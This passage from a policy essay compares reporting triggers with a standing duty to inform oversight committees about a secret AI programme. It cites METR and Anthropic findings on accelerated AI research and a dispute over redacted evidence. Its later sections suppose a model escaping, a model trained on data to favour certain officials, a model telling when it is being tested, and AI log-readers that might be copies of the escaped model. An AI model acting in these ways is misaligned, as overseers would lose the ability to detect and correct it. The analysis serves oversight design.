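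Much the same argument had arisen over the summer, and people could honestly give different answers. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI had made research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR saw, acknowledged that the company had plausibly exceeded that factor overall, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. After reading its findings for October, she thought that Anthropic had already crossed the line (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research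 right now*, 2026).

The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic said in September that its Claude models led about a quarter of its research. In informal polls in October, its staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that overall progress was about twice as fast as before.

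These figures need not conflict. Cotra explains that better models come from both better algorithms and more computing power, so doubling overall progress might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so on a simple model their labour would have to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

For the invented programme, this means the research trigger could fail in a way its drafter did not foresee. At Anthropic the share of work was 26 percent, well below the sample trigger's limit of one half. Less than two months later, the company declared that it had met its threshold for doubled progress. A committee that relied on the share of work would have received no report, and a trigger based on the staff's own estimates would probably have gone off much earlier.

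A better version would require officials to give notice, with their full range of estimates, once they could no longer rule out that the pace had doubled. METR's main analysis had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes 2, so officials would have had to give notice without first settling whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1. Some notices under this rule would be false alarms.

The calculation should also use a lower compliance rate, c, for triggers that depend on judgement. If compliance were 0.9 for three of the five sample triggers but 0.5 for the other two, the average would be 0.74. Triggers would then reveal 37 percent of unwelcome facts at q = 0.5, and would need to cover about 40 percent of them to beat the standing duty.

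A notice that a threshold has been met is not much use without the reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full version on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused by letter on 4 December because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard for others to verify.

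Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason for not publishing something was not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would receive it in confidence, and asked for the report by 11 December. In the United States, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. The company owed neither legislature such a report, so the episode does not test a duty to inform. But it gives drafters a reason to require that a notice include the measurements, the forecasts and any dissent. The sample triggers do not require this, and a director could comply with the research trigger in a single sentence.

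### When the director does not know

Both designs are open to the objection that the leaders of an AI programme may not know the facts they would have to report. Only a few engineers might know about an escape, or about the data used to make a model favour certain officials. Nobody may know that a model can tell when it is being tested. In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration of its own research only afterwards, although it was looking for one.

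If the director learns of only 60 percent of unwelcome facts, every result falls. At q = 0.5, triggers alone would reveal 0.27 of all unwelcome facts, the standing duty alone 0.18, and both together 0.36. The ranking is unchanged, so the director's ignorance is no reason to prefer one design unless that design also makes leaders look harder for such facts.

Triggers can increase what the director knows. The testing trigger requires the programme to run tests it might otherwise skip. The escape deadline runs from the moment any employee or contractor learns of the event, so a director who avoids bad news still breaks the law if the event goes unreported for 48 hours. This gives the director a strong reason to set up a system that passes such news up quickly. If these rules raised the director's knowledge of listed facts from 60 to 90 percent, triggers alone would bring out about 0.41 and both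 designs together about 0.50.

A standing duty has a weaker effect of this kind. A committee can argue that nobody can keep it "fully" informed without making inquiries, but the director can answer that the duty covers only information the programme already has. Requiring the director to question senior staff before each quarterly statement would help.

Asking staff has its limits, though, because researchers may sincerely misjudge how much of their work the AI is doing. METR (2026) criticised a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, partly for its small sample and the way the company framed the questions. It also noted from its own research that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

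Outsiders with access can catch some of what insiders miss. Anthropic has announced plans to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk staff's, to verify safety practices and report incidents. A secret programme could similarly admit inspectors with security clearances who answered to the committees, much as the joint committee's members visited the NATO bases. The inspectors would be most useful for facts that no trigger covers, because they could ask why the director had rejected the safety office's advice or read the instructions used to train a model.

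The problem will probably get worse as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic warned in its filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as its models speed up its work. Under its safety policy, it plans to record critical development activity and use AI to search the records for problems. In the hypothetical programme, evidence of an escape might be in logs that no person had read, and the agents that read them could be copies of the model that escaped. The 48-hour period would not have started, because no employee or contractor would have learned of the escape.
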